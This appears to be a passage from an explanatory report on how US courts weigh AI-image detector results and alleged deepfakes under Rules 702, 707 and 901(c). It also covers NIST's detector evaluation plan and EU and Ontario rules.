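- whether the method can be tested, and whether anyone has tested it
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards that control how people use it
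- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

The Court set no maximum error rate and described the factors as flexible. Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The last two requirements roughly match the distinction the White House science council drew in 2016 between validity in principle and validity as applied.

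Since December 2023, the text of Rule 702 has also said that the party must show all this to be more likely than not. That was already the law, but according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), many courts had been leaving the requirements to the jury. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules.

"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable, not the chance that a particular verdict it gives is right. A judge might reasonably accept the earlier example verifier, with its 5% error rates, even though only 16% of its flags are right when 1% of items are fake. The jury would therefore need to hear about the base rate as well as the error rates.

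A detector may also have several "known" error rates. For example, UnivFD's false alarm rate on smartphone photographs was 0.2% or 39%, depending on the threshold. A judge would therefore have to ask which threshold, software version and kind of image a figure came from.

The table shows how the rules apply to four things a party might offer:

| What the party offers | What the party must show in federal court |
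|---|---|
| A disputed video | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine (Rule 901) |
| An expert's opinion based on a detector | That the opinion more likely than not meets the four requirements (Rule 702) |
| A detector's result without an expert | Unsettled; draft Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements |
| A video that the other side has given good reason to think AI made | The same as for any disputed video; draft Rule 901(c) would require proof that it is more likely than not authentic |

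A detector's printout must also be authenticated, which can be confused with showing that the detector is accurate. A technician may certify that the printout came from the software, but that does not show whether the software was right. Rule 901 does mention evidence that a system "produces an accurate result", but only at the lower standard of proof.

### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

If an expert uses a detector to form an opinion, Rule 702 applies to the detector too. The rule does not clearly apply when a police officer uploads a picture to a detector and repeats the result in court. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents an officer or a victim from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

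In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The proposal exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

The comment period closed on 16 February 2026 with 59 written comments. Furman counts three that fully supported the rule, 27 that supported it with changes and 27 that opposed it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others thought the committee should wait until there was a clearer problem to solve. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad because it might cover emails and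 the contents of phones.

A more serious objection was that the rule might do the opposite of what the committee intended. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Several commenters worried that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would give parties a recognised way to avoid calling one. Lawyers would then have no expert to cross-examine about a detector's weaknesses.

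Some critics also wanted standards written for machines. One objection, in testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received for a January hearing, was that judges would have to translate the vocabulary of human expertise "into the world of machines, models and algorithms". But separate standards would lead courts to judge the same detector by one set of standards when an expert presented its result and by another when no expert did.

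In May the committee considered a revised draft that addresses several of these points. It refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could rely on other proof, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error", only in "exceptional circumstances".

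The committee also became stricter about AI systems that nobody can explain. In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), a party could compensate for the missing explanation by showing how developers had trained the system and that validation studies had found few errors. The May draft keeps that option but requires the party to show the training "through an expert".

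The note attached to the draft lists questions for judges. Applied to an image detector, they ask for much of the evidence that earlier tests often lacked:

| What the draft note tells a court to consider | What that could mean for an image detector |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data represent the case | Did they include pictures from phones like this one, and fakes from current generators? |
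| Whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances | If the exhibit is a screenshot, what are the error rates on screenshots? |
| Whether others can reproduce or audit the result | Did the party save the file, software version, threshold and raw score? |
| Whether independent evaluators have tested it and have access | Has anyone outside the company run it on thousands of images? |
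| Whether the opponent knows enough about how and why it works | Has the party disclosed known failures and the results of any other detectors it tried? |

This is a good list, but "a low rate of error" is too vague. The note would be more helpful if it listed the false alarm rate and the miss rate separately, along with the number of items each rate is based on and the number the detector failed to judge.

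The draft also leaves open whether a jury can assess AI evidence once a judge has admitted it. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without a sponsoring expert to cross-examine. Under the May draft, a party might use an expert to satisfy the judge before trial and then present the result to the jury without one. The note acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it, but such a warning would not tell jurors how often the detector is wrong.

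### From the May decision to the October meeting

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707. Members agreed that the revised version would need another round of public comment, but they wanted technical experts to examine it first. The committee therefore listed the draft for information only in its report to its parent body, which met in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the earliest the rule could take effect was now more than three years away.

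The experts spoke at the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, told the committee that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Both have worked on records of origin or watermarks, the main alternative to detectors, so they may be more willing than others to give up on detection. The panel also included the image forensics specialist Hany Farid.

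Anderson's prediction is stronger than the benchmark results support, because some detectors still distinguish fakes from genuine items well on certain kinds of material. But a court can take little reassurance from those results unless the exhibit is the same kind of material.

Neither AI proposal became law at the meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a party with an expert must satisfy Rule 702. Otherwise, it must rely on how the judge reads rules written without AI in mind.

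### The separate proposal on deepfakes

Draft Rule 707 covers evidence that a party admits came from AI. Another draft rule, 901(c), covers items that one party presents as genuine and the other calls fabricated.

Under the draft, the challenger must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone used generative AI to fabricate all or part of the item. Merely alleging that it is a deepfake is not enough. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video would ordinarily not meet this standard, because a good fake could also fool the witness.

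Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, told members that Rule 901(c) would change the results of two existing cases. In one, a New York appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake, and a dissenting judge complained that this made parties prove every recording genuine. In the other, a federal court in Virginia admitted a video on a witness's word despite a credible challenge.

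The main argument for waiting to amend the rules is that few judges have faced the problem. Of the 931 federal trial judges who answered a survey (a 45% response rate), only 15 said a litigant had challenged an item as a deepfake. A narrow majority of the judges without that experience still wanted the rules amended. The survey counts challenges, so it can't show how many fakes reached court unnoticed or how many of the 15 judges had seen a genuine item wrongly challenged.

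One reply described a case in which an informant in Texas gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. According to Brinsa, the court file contains no ruling on the material's authenticity, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication. Nobody has established that AI was involved.

The Justice Department thinks the existing rules are adequate. Its representative on the committee warned that a special rule could encourage last-minute challenges, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She also asked how anyone could make the initial showing if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra replied that there are other signs of fakery, and in September proposed adding a list of them to the note. The list includes missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, the absence of the original file,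 gaps in the record of who held the item, and independent evidence that contradicts it. Most of these concern the file's history and do not require a detector.

A detector's flag is not on that list, and it would often be too weak to satisfy even the first step. A flag from the example verifier makes it more likely than not that an item is fake only if more than 5% of comparable items are fake. If the challenger tried five such verifiers with independent errors and showed the court only one flag, that share would have to exceed about 18%.

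Detectors could have more influence at the second step. When judges decide whether to admit an item, they need not follow the evidence rules, except those on privilege. A judge might therefore consider a detector's result that Rule 702 would keep from the jury. If the committee revives the draft, it should tell judges to ask for error rates at this step too, because a false alarm could lead a judge to exclude a victim's only recording of a crime.

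### A fabricated witness in California

In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield (2025), a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, a judge identified a fake video without any validated detector. The plaintiffs had submitted the video, which appeared to show a witness giving testimony. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness had a monotone voice and a blurred, unemotional face, and that the same expressions recurred every few seconds. The judge could also compare the video with an authentic exhibit in which the real person appeared.

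Kolakowski concluded that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-generated evidence and dismissed the case in September 2025. The plaintiffs asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the ruling rested on suspicion rather than proof. Kolakowski refused in November.

The visible faults and the authentic exhibit together are strong evidence that this video is fake, but they do not give an error rate for judges who examine videos by eye. The fake was crude, and a better one would have had fewer of these faults. If other judges have accepted convincing fakes, probably nobody has written an opinion about it. A judge may also mistake a real video for a fake, since a poor connection or heavy compression can make a real witness look blurred and repetitive.

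A detector might not have improved the decision. If it had agreed with the judge, the plaintiffs could have asked for its false alarm rate on compressed video of a person talking, and if it had disagreed, its miss rate on output from that generator would have mattered. Without those figures, the detector's score would have been weaker evidence than the authentic exhibit.

### The test protocol at NIST

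The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a way to measure such figures through Guardians of Forensic Evidence, a project meant to evaluate systems that detect AI-generated material. An independent test would answer several of the questions in the Rule 707 note, although NIST does not decide what courts admit.

The plan starts by defining the task, because a detector that recognises wholly generated images may not recognise a real photograph with one altered face. The test data come from someone other than the developers and include clean and degraded files, with fakes from both older and newer generators. Comparing the results should show whether a detector has learned something general about fakes or only patterns specific to the generators in its training material. The plan also includes new tests after updates and a kit that forensic examiners can use.

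These features address weaknesses in existing benchmarks. The kit could be especially valuable if it contains files with known answers, because a laboratory could then also test how well its own staff use the software.

The protocol relies heavily on AUC, which is suitable for comparing detectors on the same files or checking whether an update has made one worse. But AUC is not tied to a particular threshold, so a judge cannot use it to determine the false alarm rate at the setting an examiner used.

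NIST could fix this without new test data. For each detector, it could publish the number of false alarms, misses and unanswered files at the vendor's default threshold, separately for clean and degraded material. It could also publish likelihood ratios for ranges of scores. To support a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would need at least about 3,000 independent examples of each important type of genuine file.

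### Rules outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act regulates some verifiers before they reach a court. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended for use by police, or on their behalf, to evaluate the reliability of evidence while they investigate or prosecute crimes. A detector that tells investigators whether a video is authentic appears to fit this description. A separate high-risk category covers AI that assists judges in researching and interpreting facts, but a newsroom's detector falls under neither category.

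The provider of a high-risk system must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, including the metrics used to measure it. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. For a detector, these would presumably include cropping, compression and generators missing from its training data. Where appropriate, the provider must also report how the system performs for particular groups of people.

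The Act does not set a maximum error rate or require separate figures for false alarms and misses, so a provider might declare only an AUC or an overall accuracy. Providers can generally assess their own compliance for these police systems, whereas under the draft note to Rule 707, courts would consider whether anyone independent has tested the system. A police force could address much of this in its contract by requiring the provider to report both error rates at the threshold the force will use and to give outside testers access.

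These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems in these categories. A police force should check the amended timetable before assuming that its vendor already has to supply the figures.

In Canada, Ontario is preparing civil court rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text that month.
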